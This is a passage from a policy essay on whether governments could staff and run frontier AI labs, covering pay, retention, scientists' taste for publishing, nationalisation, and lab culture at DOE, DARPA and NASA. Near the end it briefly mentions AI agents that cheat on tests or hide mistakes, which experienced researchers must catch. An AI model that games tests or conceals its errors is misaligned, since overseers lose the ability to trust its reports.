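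A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), such as Los Alamos, isn't bound by the federal pay scale, but its budget still limits what it can pay. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. That is about $186,000 per person, which has to cover buildings and equipment as well as pay. The government also caps how much of each contractor employee's pay it will reimburse, at $646,000 in 2024, although agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. So an FFRDC could legally hire a few people at roughly market rates, but to hire hundreds it would need a budget several times larger than the Software Engineering Institute's.

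A state-owned company has the most freedom, since it has its own payroll and could in principle issue shares to its staff.

### How the British and American institutes have done

Despite its pay, the AI Security Institute has hired people from frontier labs. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, think a European public lab could recruit the same way, by first hiring well-known scientists whom others want to work with. They cite Irving and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who joined the institute's American counterpart.

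This is good evidence that a government can staff a research body of about a hundred people at a small fraction of what frontier labs pay. It is weaker evidence about a lab that trains frontier models, because the institute's testing work attracts people with a particular interest in safety and government, and there may not be thousands of them. Some of its staff may also be rich already from earlier jobs.

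There is little evidence about how long the institute's recruits stay, and most of it concerns leaders. Leung joined in 2023 and was still there in September 2026, when the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. Three years is a long time in this industry, but senior people with influence over policy have reasons to stay that junior engineers lack. In October 2026 the institute's job board listed eight openings, at least four of which were open-ended invitations to express interest, including one for research directors. The institute may be struggling to fill senior posts, or it may take strong candidates whenever they appear.

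The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does similar work with less freedom over pay. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the Federation of American Scientists complains that federal hiring and funding rules slow its recruitment and make its pay uncompetitive. It has also been less politically stable. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025, a few weeks after the change of president, and later joined Anthropic. That June, the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the center's name and gave it a new mission.

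The British institute also replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, but it has kept working under three prime ministers. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote to the third in November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The two institutes differ in both pay and politics, and with only two cases it is hard to know how much of the contrast comes from each. Still, a higher salary would not have protected an American official from a new president with different priorities.

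### Private labs lose people too

Google DeepMind used to boast that nobody ever left, according to *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). In June 2026 it lost two of its best-known researchers within days of each other. Noam Shazeer, who helped build Google's first chatbot based on a large language model, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein shapes, went to Anthropic. David Silver, one of DeepMind's earliest employees, had already left to start his own company.

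It isn't clear that they left over money. Google had brought Shazeer back in 2024 through a deal in which it reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license his start-up's technology, and he left again within two years. In Jumper's case, Kahn describes a sense that science had become less of a priority at DeepMind. We can't estimate the retention rate of a lab with thousands of staff from three exceptional people, but their departures show that a very rich private employer can fail to keep the researchers it most wants.

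Broader figures are easy to misread. Citing data from People in AI, 宁明亮Seerning reports that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. That is a lot of movement, but turning it into a rate would require the number Meta employed at the start. If it had 4,000, it lost about 20 per cent of them. If it had 2,000, it lost about 39 per cent. (Both sums assume that none of the leavers had joined during the year.)

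The same data put the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers at only 0.8 years, but rapid hiring could explain that even if nobody left. Its research staff had grown by about 150 per cent, and a lab that goes from 100 researchers to 250 in a year must have at least 150 who joined that year, so its median tenure has to be under a year. The company as a whole had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026). Any two-year retention figure for Anthropic in late 2026 could therefore cover fewer than a fifth as many people as now work there.

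A state lab can lose some researchers and still do as well as its private rivals, but it has to replace them, and low pay may hurt most when it tries to hire those replacements. Meta could lose 785 research scientists in a year and end up only seven short because it could afford to hire 778 more.

### What matching private pay would cost

If a government hired 300 researchers at $200,000 each, their pay would come to $60 million a year. At Anthropic's average cost, it would come to about $385 million, or $325 million more.

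That sum is large for a research institute but small for a lab that trains frontier models. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Doubling this gives the annual figure used in the table, about $17.9 billion.

| Pay per researcher | Cost of 300 researchers a year | As a share of $17.9 billion |
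|---|---|---|
| $200,000, about the US federal ceiling | $60 million | 0.3% |
| $1 million, five times the ceiling | $300 million | 1.7% |
| $1.28 million, Anthropic's average | $385 million | 2.2% |
| About $3.1 million, OpenAI's London average | $920 million | 5.1% |
| Anthropic's average for 290 people and $100 million each for 10 stars | $1.37 billion | 7.7% |

Some of Anthropic's computing serves customers and does not train models. If training took only a quarter of it, each share in the table would be four times as large, and paying Anthropic's average would cost about 9 per cent of the training budget. That still seems affordable for a government that has already decided to buy the computers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, so a state that wants to compete at that scale would spend much more on computing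 than on researchers' pay.

A frontier lab needs more than 300 people, though. Paying 5,300 employees at Anthropic's average would cost $6.8 billion a year, compared with about $1.1 billion at the federal pay ceiling. A state lab with no sales department could manage with fewer, but engineers who run data centres and train models could also earn high pay elsewhere.

The calculation also assumes that private labs would let 300 researchers go without raising their own offers. Companies may base their bids on what they would lose if a rival got the person, including the cost of training runs that fail without the right expertise. If so, a well-funded public lab would push up the price. The number of people who have trained a frontier model is limited, so in the short run much of the extra public money would raise their pay rather than increase their number.

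The Federation of American Scientists expects a body that only tests models to need millions of dollars a year in computing, not billions, so staff would be its main expense. Giving 300 testers Anthropic's average pay would cost about three times the budget of the Software Engineering Institute. Money is a real obstacle for this kind of lab, though it is also the kind that has recruited best without high pay.

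### Law and politics

The harder problem for a state-run frontier lab is getting permission to spend the money on salaries. Legislatures write the pay rules and can change them, and the British technical allowance shows that a government can sometimes raise pay within its existing system. But a new PhD paid twice the federal ceiling would earn about as much as the US president, whose salary is $400,000, and a senior researcher on $1.28 million would earn more than three times that. Few politicians would want to defend these salaries to voters, especially if the lab was created to take AI out of the hands of the rich.

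The public tolerates very high pay for some public employees. Several American state universities pay their football coach more than $10 million a year, partly because the team brings in money and everyone can see whether it wins. A state lab that sold a popular AI service might be able to justify high salaries on similar grounds. This would be harder for a lab that did secret defence work, or safety research where success meant preventing accidents.

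Governments also struggle to match the shares that private labs offer. A share award that becomes available over four years gives a researcher a reason to stay for all four, and it grows in value if the lab does well. A government agency could promise a cash bonus for staying, but researchers would have good reason to discount it, because in the United States Congress sets most agency budgets a year at a time and a new administration may not want to honour the plan. Private shares can also become worthless, but someone who valued Anthropic's shares at half their stated worth would still count the average package at around $770,000, nearly four times the federal ceiling.

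The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that companies have so much more talent than governments partly because investors expect to make trillions from superintelligence and fund salaries accordingly. He thought this would take a long time to correct, and he would start by regulating the companies more seriously. On his account, the gap between company and government pay would narrow if investors lost confidence in those returns.

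### Letting the dissatisfied leave

Schneier and Sanders's August plan to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if they fail, and to pay their staff at civil-service rates, depends on something like that happening. They would let unhappy employees leave, and suggest that the surviving private labs might no longer be able to offer much more. They also hope some staff would welcome a return to the companies' original missions.

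An average Anthropic employee who moved to the federal ceiling would take a pay cut of about 84 per cent. Even if a crash cut private pay by two-thirds, the average would still be more than twice the ceiling. Google and Meta would also still be hiring, and both can pay researchers out of their advertising profits. The proposal would work much better if the whole industry collapsed at once than if two companies failed while the others carried on.

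Researchers with the best outside offers would be the most likely to leave, and they are often the hardest to replace. Some would stay out of loyalty to the mission, and others because they had no other offers.

Hiring would be a slower problem but perhaps a worse one. A lab of 300 researchers that loses 30 per cent of them each year has to hire 90 a year to stay the same size. If nationalisation left the rate of departures unchanged, which is optimistic, but lower pay cut hiring to 30 a year, the staff would fall to 240 after one year, 198 after two and 169 after three, and eventually settle at 100. These figures are invented, but any lab with a stable headcount would shrink if it kept losing people at the same rate and hired fewer.

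The lab could compromise by paying market rates only to the people it most needs to keep. If 30 of the 300 earned $1.28 million and the rest earned $200,000, the total would be about $92 million, less than a quarter of the cost of paying everyone Anthropic's average. The lab would have to admit that civil-service pay isn't enough for everyone, and the other 270, many of whom would have good offers too, might resent the difference.

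The plan is more plausible if the lab stays behind the frontier. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A public lab could adapt such models for schools, hospitals and government offices without hiring many people who can train the next frontier model. Schneier and Sanders might well accept staying behind, since they want their lab to pursue useful AI and give up the race for artificial general intelligence. But the government would not need to take over OpenAI or Anthropic to build such a lab.

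## What besides pay decides where researchers work, and would they work for a state?

The UK's AI Security Institute has hired people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for a small fraction of what those companies pay, so these recruits must have wanted something besides money. They might have wanted freedom to publish, the chance to examine the newest models, or a purpose they believed in. A government can offer some of these more easily than it can pay a million dollars a year. The most careful measurements of how much researchers value such benefits come from biology, so they are a rough guide to AI.

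### What biologists gave up to publish

Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, tried to put a monetary value on scientists' taste for science. In 1998 and 1999 he surveyed biologists with doctorates looking for permanent research jobs, and 107 of them described 223 offers. After he dropped non-research jobs and people with only one offer, 166 offers to 66 people remained.

He needed people with several offers because comparing different people can give the wrong answer. Suppose Anna, who is exceptionally able, can earn $80,000 at a lab that lets her publish or $100,000 at one that doesn't. Ben, who is less able, can earn $48,000 or $60,000. For either of them, publishing means earning 20 per cent less. If Anna takes the job that allows publishing and Ben takes the one that doesn't, she earns $80,000 and he earns $60,000. Anyone who saw only those two salaries would conclude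 that employers pay extra to scientists who publish.

Stern's data could mislead in the same way. Across all the offers, employers that allowed publishing seemed to pay about 3 per cent more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When he compared offers made to the same person, those employers paid about 25 per cent less. At that rate, a biologist with a $60,000 offer from a lab that allowed publishing could have earned about $80,000 at one that didn't. The 2004 journal version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* reports the same pattern.

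The estimate relies on at most about a dozen offers from employers that forbade publishing, because the salary analysis covered 123 offers and more than nine in ten of the jobs allowed it. The discount was also smaller, and only marginally significant, when Stern left out university jobs. But he found similar results when he measured scientific freedom in other ways. Outside universities, employers with the strongest incentives to publish paid about 20 per cent less than those with the weakest. Employers that let biologists continue their existing projects also paid less, though part of that gap came from differences between types of employer.

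Some of the offers came from government laboratories. Stern's interviews suggested that biologists saw public-sector research jobs as much like jobs in private firms, apart from the organisation's formal status. Working for the state seems to have neither attracted nor deterred these biologists, but the jobs were in biology, and they might have felt differently about weapons work.

The American civil service could not pay enough to hire an AI researcher, even one who accepted 25 per cent less than the market rate. Anthropic's average cost per employee is $1.28 million, and 25 per cent less than that is $960,000, nearly five times the federal pay ceiling. The discount could still help a contractor-operated lab or a state-owned company, which might be able to pay most of the market rate.

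The discount would not save a frontier lab much money either. Stern calculated that a firm paying 20 per cent less could employ nearly 15 per cent more scientists if salaries made up two-thirds of its research budget, but at a frontier lab, computing costs far more than researchers do. Scientific freedom would mainly help a state lab attract people whom its pay rules would otherwise prevent it from hiring.

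### Scientists who don't mind secrecy

Some scientists don't care much about publishing. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering. Those who wanted to work in industry had a weaker taste for science than those who wanted academic careers. They cared more about salary and access to resources, and were more interested in work close to a finished product. Companies therefore draw on a group that would give up less pay for academic freedom.

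Later surveys asked students directly to choose between jobs that allowed publishing and jobs that restricted it but paid more. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates who were about to look for work and found that some were unwilling to give up publishing. *The Price of Silence* (Roach and Sauermann) surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists and found that some would give it up without extra pay. These were answers to a questionnaire, while Stern's biologists had real job offers. But the surveys cover far more people, and they show how much preferences vary, which a single average discount hides.

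That spread means a small state lab could get a much bigger discount than a large one. Suppose 1,000 qualified researchers would consider a job at a state lab that let them publish. Of these, 200 would accept half their market pay, another 300 would accept three-quarters, and the remaining 500 would want all of it. A lab of 100 could fill every post at half pay. A lab of 400 would have to offer three-quarters, and a lab of 600 would have to offer the full rate, at least to the last 100 people it hired. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate one reason a body the size of the AI Security Institute can recruit more cheaply than a frontier lab could.

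Researchers who accept lower pay needn't be the weaker ones. In Stern's sample, biologists who commanded higher salaries were somewhat more likely to take a job that allowed publishing. *Taste for Science, Academic Boundary Spanning and Inventive Performance* matched a survey of scientists and engineers in industry with their patents. Those motivated by intellectual challenge, independence and contributing to society produced more novel and influential inventions. This doesn't prove that freedom made them more inventive, since inventive people may simply want more freedom, but the association matters more than its cause when a lab is deciding whom to recruit.

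A state lab gets none of this benefit if it keeps its work secret. A lab that trained models for the armed forces would probably stop its staff from publishing much of their work, and so would have to pay as much as a secretive private lab. A lab that studied how models fail and published its results could offer researchers the freedom to publish, which many frontier companies restrict.

### Computers and unreleased models

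AI researchers also care about equipment, and private labs have an advantage there that biology firms in the 1990s lacked. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas and Bharat Chandar of Stanford have watched friends and colleagues leave both universities for AI companies. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026), they write that researchers at the labs use models months ahead of anything the public can try. At OpenAI, the median researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. Frazier and Chandar stayed at their universities, but they worry that society is losing the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

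For some safety researchers, access to the models is close to a requirement of the job. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a guide for people considering posts at frontier labs, lists several kinds of work that benefit from it, including testing whether a model could carry out a specific threat and building deliberately flawed models to try out ways of detecting the flaws. Even interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has come to need more computing power. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that companies and well-funded non-profits increasingly do the safety research that universities might once have done, because they have more resources and can move faster.

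A government can buy computers, and voters are less likely to resent a large computing bill than a million-dollar salary. Frontier models are harder to obtain. A state that took over an existing lab would have them immediately, while a new public lab would have to train its own or borrow them. Limited borrowing is already possible under an American executive order of June 2026, which, according to the Cairo Review, lets companies voluntarily give the government access to new models 30 days before release. Government testers could then see a model before the public does, but well after the people who trained it.

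It isn't clear how much pay researchers would give up for better equipment. In Stern's full sample, employers with cutting-edge equipment paid more, though the pattern disappeared when he left out university jobs. Rich employers may be able to afford both higher pay and better equipment. If frontier labs are like that, a state lab with excellent computers would match one of their attractions but couldn't pay researchers less in return.

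### Pay, mission and culture together

Glenn Lockwood has worked in US government supercomputing and in the AI infrastructure industry. In 2024 he read a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator report that urged the American government to build its own AI, from chips to applications, partly with "a more affordable mission-driven staff". In *A critique of the call for public AI*, he replied that no such staff exists in AI. He believes in the public mission more than most people in big technology companies do, but he thinks talent will keep leaving government until it offers competitive total pay, a clear and compelling mission, and a culture that supports its best performers.

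He thinks ambitious people would still be frustrated if only their pay rose. He says government works by consensus and so moves at the pace of the slowest thinker. It also has few ways to deal with poor performers, who may keep a salary for life with no important duties, and he says one bad employee can demoralise a whole group. If he is right, each good person who left could prompt others to leave by making the place less attractive.

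Lockwood also recalls working for a contractor when Congress failed to pass a budget. The contractor kept paying him until the politicians reached an agreement. He asks what would happen to a public AI system in the same situation, since a data centre full of idle chips loses a great deal of money in days.

Most of these complaints are about government agencies. Lockwood defends the Department of Energy's use of contractors to run laboratories such as Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. He objects to absorbing that work into the federal government because he thinks even more oversight and paperwork would slow it down. But he doesn't think a contractor-operated lab should compete with industry to train frontier models. He would rather see the government work with the companies, because duplicating their work is so expensive.

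Lockwood's account is valuable because few people who write about public AI have done both kinds of work. But it is one person's experience, and he says he is not an expert in AI or policy. His weakest claim is that affordable, mission-driven AI staff don't exist, since the AI Security Institute has hired some. Stern's study of biologists also suggests that researchers trade one attraction against another, so a lab that is unusually good in one respect can be a little worse in another and still attract them.

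Lockwood and Stern can both be right if people will give up only a limited share of their pay for other things they value. Someone might give up a quarter for a mission, but not five-sixths, and perhaps nothing if the office can't get anything done. In that case, a state lab that met only one of Lockwood's conditions, even very well, would recruit a small group of committed people. To staff a frontier lab, it would probably have to come close to meeting all three.

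### Researchers the state turns away

Some researchers who would be willing to work for a state may not be allowed to. The export order that forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models in June 2026 applied to every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, according to the wording Froman quotes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. While the order lasted, some Anthropic employees could not legally use the company's strongest models.

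The economist Tyler Cowen argued in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*, that the order would do lasting harm by making it much harder for American labs to recruit foreigners, who make up a significant share of their best people. His examples were Demis Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy, who grew up outside the United States and became some of the best-known figures in the field.

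The order applied to a private company, so a government can shut out foreign researchers without owning the lab. State ownership could make the exclusion permanent. In the United States, security clearances normally go only to citizens, so a state-run lab that classified its main work would lose most of its foreign staff at once. A lab with 120 foreign researchers out of 300 would lose more people this way than if 30 per cent of its staff resigned in a year. A lab that did mostly unclassified work could avoid this, as could an intergovernmental body owned by several countries.

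### Refusing military work

A researcher may be happy to work for a government on medicine or safety testing and still refuse to work on weapons. The best-known case in AI was at a private company, Google, where thousands of employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then decided not to renew its contract, and the programme continued with other contractors.

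The protest changed what Google did, partly because the contract was a small part of its business and annoying its engineers could do it more harm than losing the contract. A state-run lab wouldn't have the same reason to give way if its owner was also its main customer. Employees would be protesting the work the lab was set up to do, and managers would have no other business to rely on. Those who objected could ask for different work or resign.

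In 2026, Anthropic itself refused to cross its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those limits applied to everyone's work, so an employee who shared the company's objections didn't have to raise them alone. Two years earlier, Lockwood had written that he couldn't picture a successful company withholding a critical product from the government over a political difference. A researcher who joined Anthropic because of those limits would have good reason to leave if a government owner removed them, even if pay stayed the same.

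Employees who refuse military work might also bring about the government control they were trying to avoid, although their refusal would make a takeover less useful to the government. The Cairo Review lists an employee revolt against defence work among the events that might lead American officials to intervene rather than leave AI to the market. Officials could use export controls, security classifications, their power as a customer, or the Defense Production Act. The Cairo Review also mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and treats the wording as a sign of contingency planning.

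Some AI researchers would probably work for a state. People who want to work on defence already have employers to choose from, and a national lab would give them another. A government takeover would probably change who works at the lab. Those with the strongest objections would leave first, leaving the government with staff less inclined to object to its next order.

### Could the staff stop a takeover by leaving?

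In his post, Cowen also lists as a constraint on policy that the American government could not nationalise the leading AI companies and then run them effectively, but he doesn't explain why. One obvious possibility is that researchers would leave, because a government can seize computers, contracts and the files that contain a trained model, but it can't make the people who understand them stay.

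According to the Cairo Review, the same problem would restrain China, even though its government has far more power over its companies. A nationalised Chinese lab that lost its best researchers, or spent its time reporting to officials, could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. Chinese policy documents emphasise attracting talent, reforming pay, and letting people move between companies and research institutes. Such policies would be less necessary if the government could simply order researchers to produce good work.

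A threat to resign works only if many people are willing to leave together. A researcher who resigns alone gives up a good job and changes very little. If enough colleagues go too, the lab may have to negotiate, but each person has to guess what the others will do. A public letter helps because everyone can count the signatures, although signing is much easier than resigning.

Researchers who want to leave also need somewhere to go. If the government took over only OpenAI, its staff could move to Google, Meta or Anthropic, which would gladly hire them. If it took over every American frontier lab at once, researchers who wanted to do the same work would have to go abroad or start a company without the computers and models they had left behind. The threat to quit is therefore stronger against a partial takeover, such as Schneier and Sanders's plan to nationalise two failed companies, than against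 a takeover of the whole industry.

The main reply is that AI will soon do so much of the research that the government won't need the staff. At OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days of agent work for every human day, agents would do about three-quarters of the combined work. A lab that lost half its researchers would then lose only 12 per cent of its output if the agents could carry on without the people who directed them, but 50 per cent if every agent depended on a particular researcher to set its tasks and check its results.

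| Agent work per day of human work | Can agents carry on without their researchers? | Output lost if half leave | Output lost if nine in ten leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 days | No | 50% | 90% |
| 3.1 days | Yes | 12% | 22% |
| 20 days | Yes | 2% | 4% |

The reply therefore depends less on how much work agents do than on whether they can do it alone. A lab whose agents did 20 days of work for each human day would still lose half its output if those agents stopped whenever their researchers left. In 2026, labs are probably somewhere between the first two rows. Researchers who stayed could take over some of their former colleagues' agents, but they would know less about the projects and have less time to check each result.

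The table also gives every day of work equal weight. If agents write most of the code while a few people decide which experiments are worth a hundred million dollars of computing, losing those people could waste much of what the agents produce. Experienced researchers also matter for safety, because someone has to notice when an agent has cheated on a test or hidden a mistake. A lab that had just lost half of them would be worse at this.

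Automation would help private owners too. If it made researchers dispensable, a state lab's low pay would matter much less, because private labs would have little reason to outbid it. But researchers would also lose much of their power to refuse an order, whoever gave it. In Hart and colleagues' model, L would fall towards zero, because almost none of a project's value would leave with the person who had run it.

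A frontier lab would probably still suffer great damage if most of its researchers left, so a government planning a takeover would have to offer them reasons to stay. Their departure could do less damage within a few years if AI agents learn to choose and check their own experiments. That possibility gives a government that doesn't want to bargain with the staff a reason to wait, and it gives researchers who want conditions on a takeover, such as limits on military use, a reason to demand them early.

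## How does state ownership change the culture of a research lab?

Lockwood's complaint that government moves at the pace of its slowest thinker comes from one engineer's experience, but a much larger inquiry reached a similar view. In 2014 Congress set up a commission to examine the US Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from particle physics to nuclear weapons. The commissioners visited every lab and found that many had a poor relationship with the department that owned them.

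A lab's culture also includes how long it will wait for results, how freely it shares them, and how it treats staff who report hazards. State-owned organisations often differ from one another on all of these as much as they differ from companies.

### Speed and autonomy

Contractors run 16 of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. In principle, the government decides what research it wants and the contractor decides how to do it. Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues (2015), reporting for a commission that reviewed the laboratories, found that both sides had often stopped keeping to this division. Laboratories pursued their own interests without telling the department, and the department responded by supervising individual transactions. After a few contractors managed their laboratories badly, the department tightened the rules for all contractors, even in low-risk matters such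 as personnel and business services.

Many decisions needed approval at several levels. The commissioners repeat a saying that almost anyone in the chain could say no, but only the person at the top could say yes. If six officials must approve a request, and each independently approves nine requests in ten, only 53 per cent of requests get through. Glauthier and colleagues also found that each level added its own margin of safety. If each of the six adds 10 per cent, the final margin is 77 per cent larger than the engineers first proposed.

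Money was just as hard to move. Congress made one appropriation for nuclear weapons work in 2014, but Congress and the department then divided it into 1,278 pots before it reached the sites. Larger transfers between pots needed congressional approval, which took three to six months. A frontier lab that discovers one training method works much better than another will want to move its computers and staff to it that week.

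The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, disagreed that excessive oversight was the main problem. Its *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight* argues that the commission's recommendations were unlikely to improve the most troubled laboratories. However, the Energy Department and two of its advisory bodies largely agreed with the commission, according to *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs* (Ambrose, 2016). The department's agreement is stronger evidence than complaints from laboratory managers, who have an obvious reason to object to inspectors, because the department had much less reason to admit that it supervised the laboratories badly.

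The commission's remedy might not help an AI lab, though. Glauthier and colleagues wanted contractors to have more freedom in unclassified work without major hazards, but accepted that the department needed its own rules for everything else. A state-run frontier lab would probably do a lot of hazardous or classified work, and so still face most of the supervision.

State ownership doesn't always produce this much oversight. The US Department of Energy had much better relations with its Pacific Northwest and Brookhaven laboratories in 2015 than ten years earlier, though it had owned them throughout. Burdensome inspections were most common at the weapons laboratories. The department had halved its local oversight staff at some laboratories that could show their internal checks worked.

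The terms of the contract matter too. The department offered most contractors a fee that depended on an annual evaluation. At Los Alamos, the fee could be as much as $63.4 million a year. Glauthier and colleagues thought this arrangement encouraged box-ticking. NASA, the US space agency, had switched to a fixed fee at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory about six years earlier, and staff there said bureaucracy decreased. The laboratory still had a reason to do good work, because NASA could give it more or less research.

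One of the 17, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, has no contractor, and its staff are civil servants. Glauthier and colleagues judged that it produced good research less consistently than the best of the others, and they suggested that the department consider handing the research to a contractor. This is weak evidence against government agencies, because a contractor-run laboratory with the same mixture of duties might have done no better. Only about 10 per cent of the laboratory's funding supported its own research. The rest went to outside projects and to managing them, so its director had a different job from the other directors.

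DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for speculative research, is the usual example of a fast government agency. Its programme managers typically serve for three to five years and can start or end projects with few layers of approval. Because they will soon leave, they have little reason to spend years defending a budget. Outsiders can also see who ran a project, which gives that person a stronger incentive to do it well, according to Dewatripont and colleagues' reasoning about officials' careers.

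But DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It pays universities and companies to do the research, so its record shows that a government can choose projects quickly, but not whether it can run a large lab quickly. Short terms might also be bad for a frontier lab. If the managers of a training programme left every four years, they would take with them much of the knowledge of why the system works the way it does.

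Lockwood argues that government supercomputers arrive late because building the first machine of its kind is hard and risky. Private labs take the same kind of risk when they build very large data centres, which is another reason not to blame every delay on state ownership.

### Patience

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), the best-known study of patience in science, compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a patient private charity, with similar biologists who relied on grants from the US National Institutes of Health, an impatient government agency. In theory, a government could wait longer than a private funder for research to succeed, because it doesn't need to make a profit.

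The institute funded people and let them choose their projects. It appointed them for about five years at a time, was lenient about early failure at the first review, and gave anyone it dropped time to find other funding. A standard government grant lasted three to five years and paid for a project described in advance. A scientist whose project had failed would struggle to renew the grant.

The institute picks outstanding scientists, so for a fair comparison, Azoulay and colleagues measured 73 people it appointed between 1993 and 1995 against 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. They used each person's earlier record to estimate how likely the institute was to choose them, and gave more weight to the prize-winners who most resembled the people it chose. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

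Suppose a Howard Hughes biologist published two very influential papers in the years before the appointment and six in the years after, while comparable prize-winners went from two to three. The estimated effect of the appointment would be three papers, which is the biologist's gain of four minus the prize-winners' gain of one. Subtracting the prize-winners' gain removes the improvement that a talented scientist in mid-career would probably have made anyway.

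Azoulay and colleagues estimated that the appointments raised the number of papers by 39 per cent and the number in the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The institute's scientists also published more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

The study tests funding rules and provides little evidence about ownership. Both groups worked at public and private universities that neither the institute nor the government ran. Governments and private firms could each choose whether to adopt the institute's rules. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the institute gave its scientists more money as well as more time, and its selectors may have noticed promise that didn't appear in a publication record.

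American national laboratories have a small version of the same freedom, because they can spend part of their budgets on research they choose themselves. Glauthier and colleagues wanted Congress to restore the limit on this spending to a full 6 per cent of a laboratory's budget. They also thought laboratories should pursue competing approaches early in a line of research, and that the department should consolidate them once one was clearly best. Aghion and colleagues' model leads to much the same advice, with freedom in the early stages and direction in the late ones.

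Annual budgets make long-term research difficult. When Congress can't agree on a budget, it passes a temporary measure that continues funding with restrictions. One change in the law increased the number of categories the department had to control during these periods from 30 to more than 300, and money reached the laboratories late. A researcher with a secure job and a ten-year project might still be unable to buy equipment in October.

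A rich private owner can be very patient. Google paid for years of DeepMind's work on protein structure, which had no obvious product. But the same owner can change its priorities, which may be one reason John Jumper left in 2026. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity, may be patient less because it is private than because it has its own endowment and doesn't have to satisfy voters or shareholders.

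### Openness

The US government owned the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and ran it in extreme secrecy. General Leslie Groves, who commanded it, wanted each person to know only what their job required. Scientists at one site often couldn't discuss their work with those at another. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, insisted on more openness there and held a regular colloquium where its scientists could hear about one another's problems.

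Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, later described how secrecy had slowed work there. He supervised young technicians who did long calculations on mechanical tabulating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. Feynman told this story decades later and may have exaggerated. The technicians had also reorganised their work, though partly because they finally understood it.

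Secrecy could also be dangerous. Workers at Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium, didn't know enough about the material to store it safely. Feynman visited to explain the risk, and the engineers changed the plant's design. An AI lab that kept its security engineers ignorant of what its models could do would make a similar mistake.

State-owned science can also be very open. The treaty that created CERN requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available, and forbids military work. CERN and the Manhattan Project were both public, employed some of the best physicists of their time and spent enormous sums, but only the Manhattan Project had an enemy to beat.

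Private AI labs have become more secretive as competition has increased. In 2017 Google researchers published the design that nearly all of today's large language models use. OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT, which threatened Google's main business. By April 2025 Google still owned its researchers' work, but according to the Financial Times, Google DeepMind was waiting six months to publish generative AI papers it considered strategic and had made researchers get more approvals before publishing.

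The extra approvals at DeepMind also suggest that a large company can acquire some of the habits that Glauthier and colleagues found in the Energy Department. Researchers there had to persuade more people before acting, and any of those people could cause a delay.

But state secrecy is usually harsher. A researcher loses some credit from a six-month delay, while a government may classify work for decades and prosecute people who reveal it. Researchers who move between AI companies take a good deal of knowledge with them, even if they copy no files, but someone who leaves a weapons laboratory can't use classified knowledge in a new job. A government can also impose these rules on labs it doesn't own. American law has restricted information about nuclear weapons since 1946, including information that private companies produce.

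### Warnings at NASA

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986, when a seal in a booster rocket failed on a cold morning. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the private company that made the boosters, had argued against launching. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers to please an important customer. A presidential commission later found that the senior officials who approved the launch didn't know about the engineers' objections.

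A shuttle launch had to pass several levels of review, but warnings grew weaker as they went up, and the people at the top received a more optimistic account than the engineers would have given. *What will be AI's Challenger disaster* (Pike, 2025) describes overly optimistic safety assessments and pressure on teams to proceed despite known risks.

Feynman, who served on the commission, became so critical of NASA that he nearly dissented from the commission's report, according to an article on the OECD's website about lessons for AI developers. He found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

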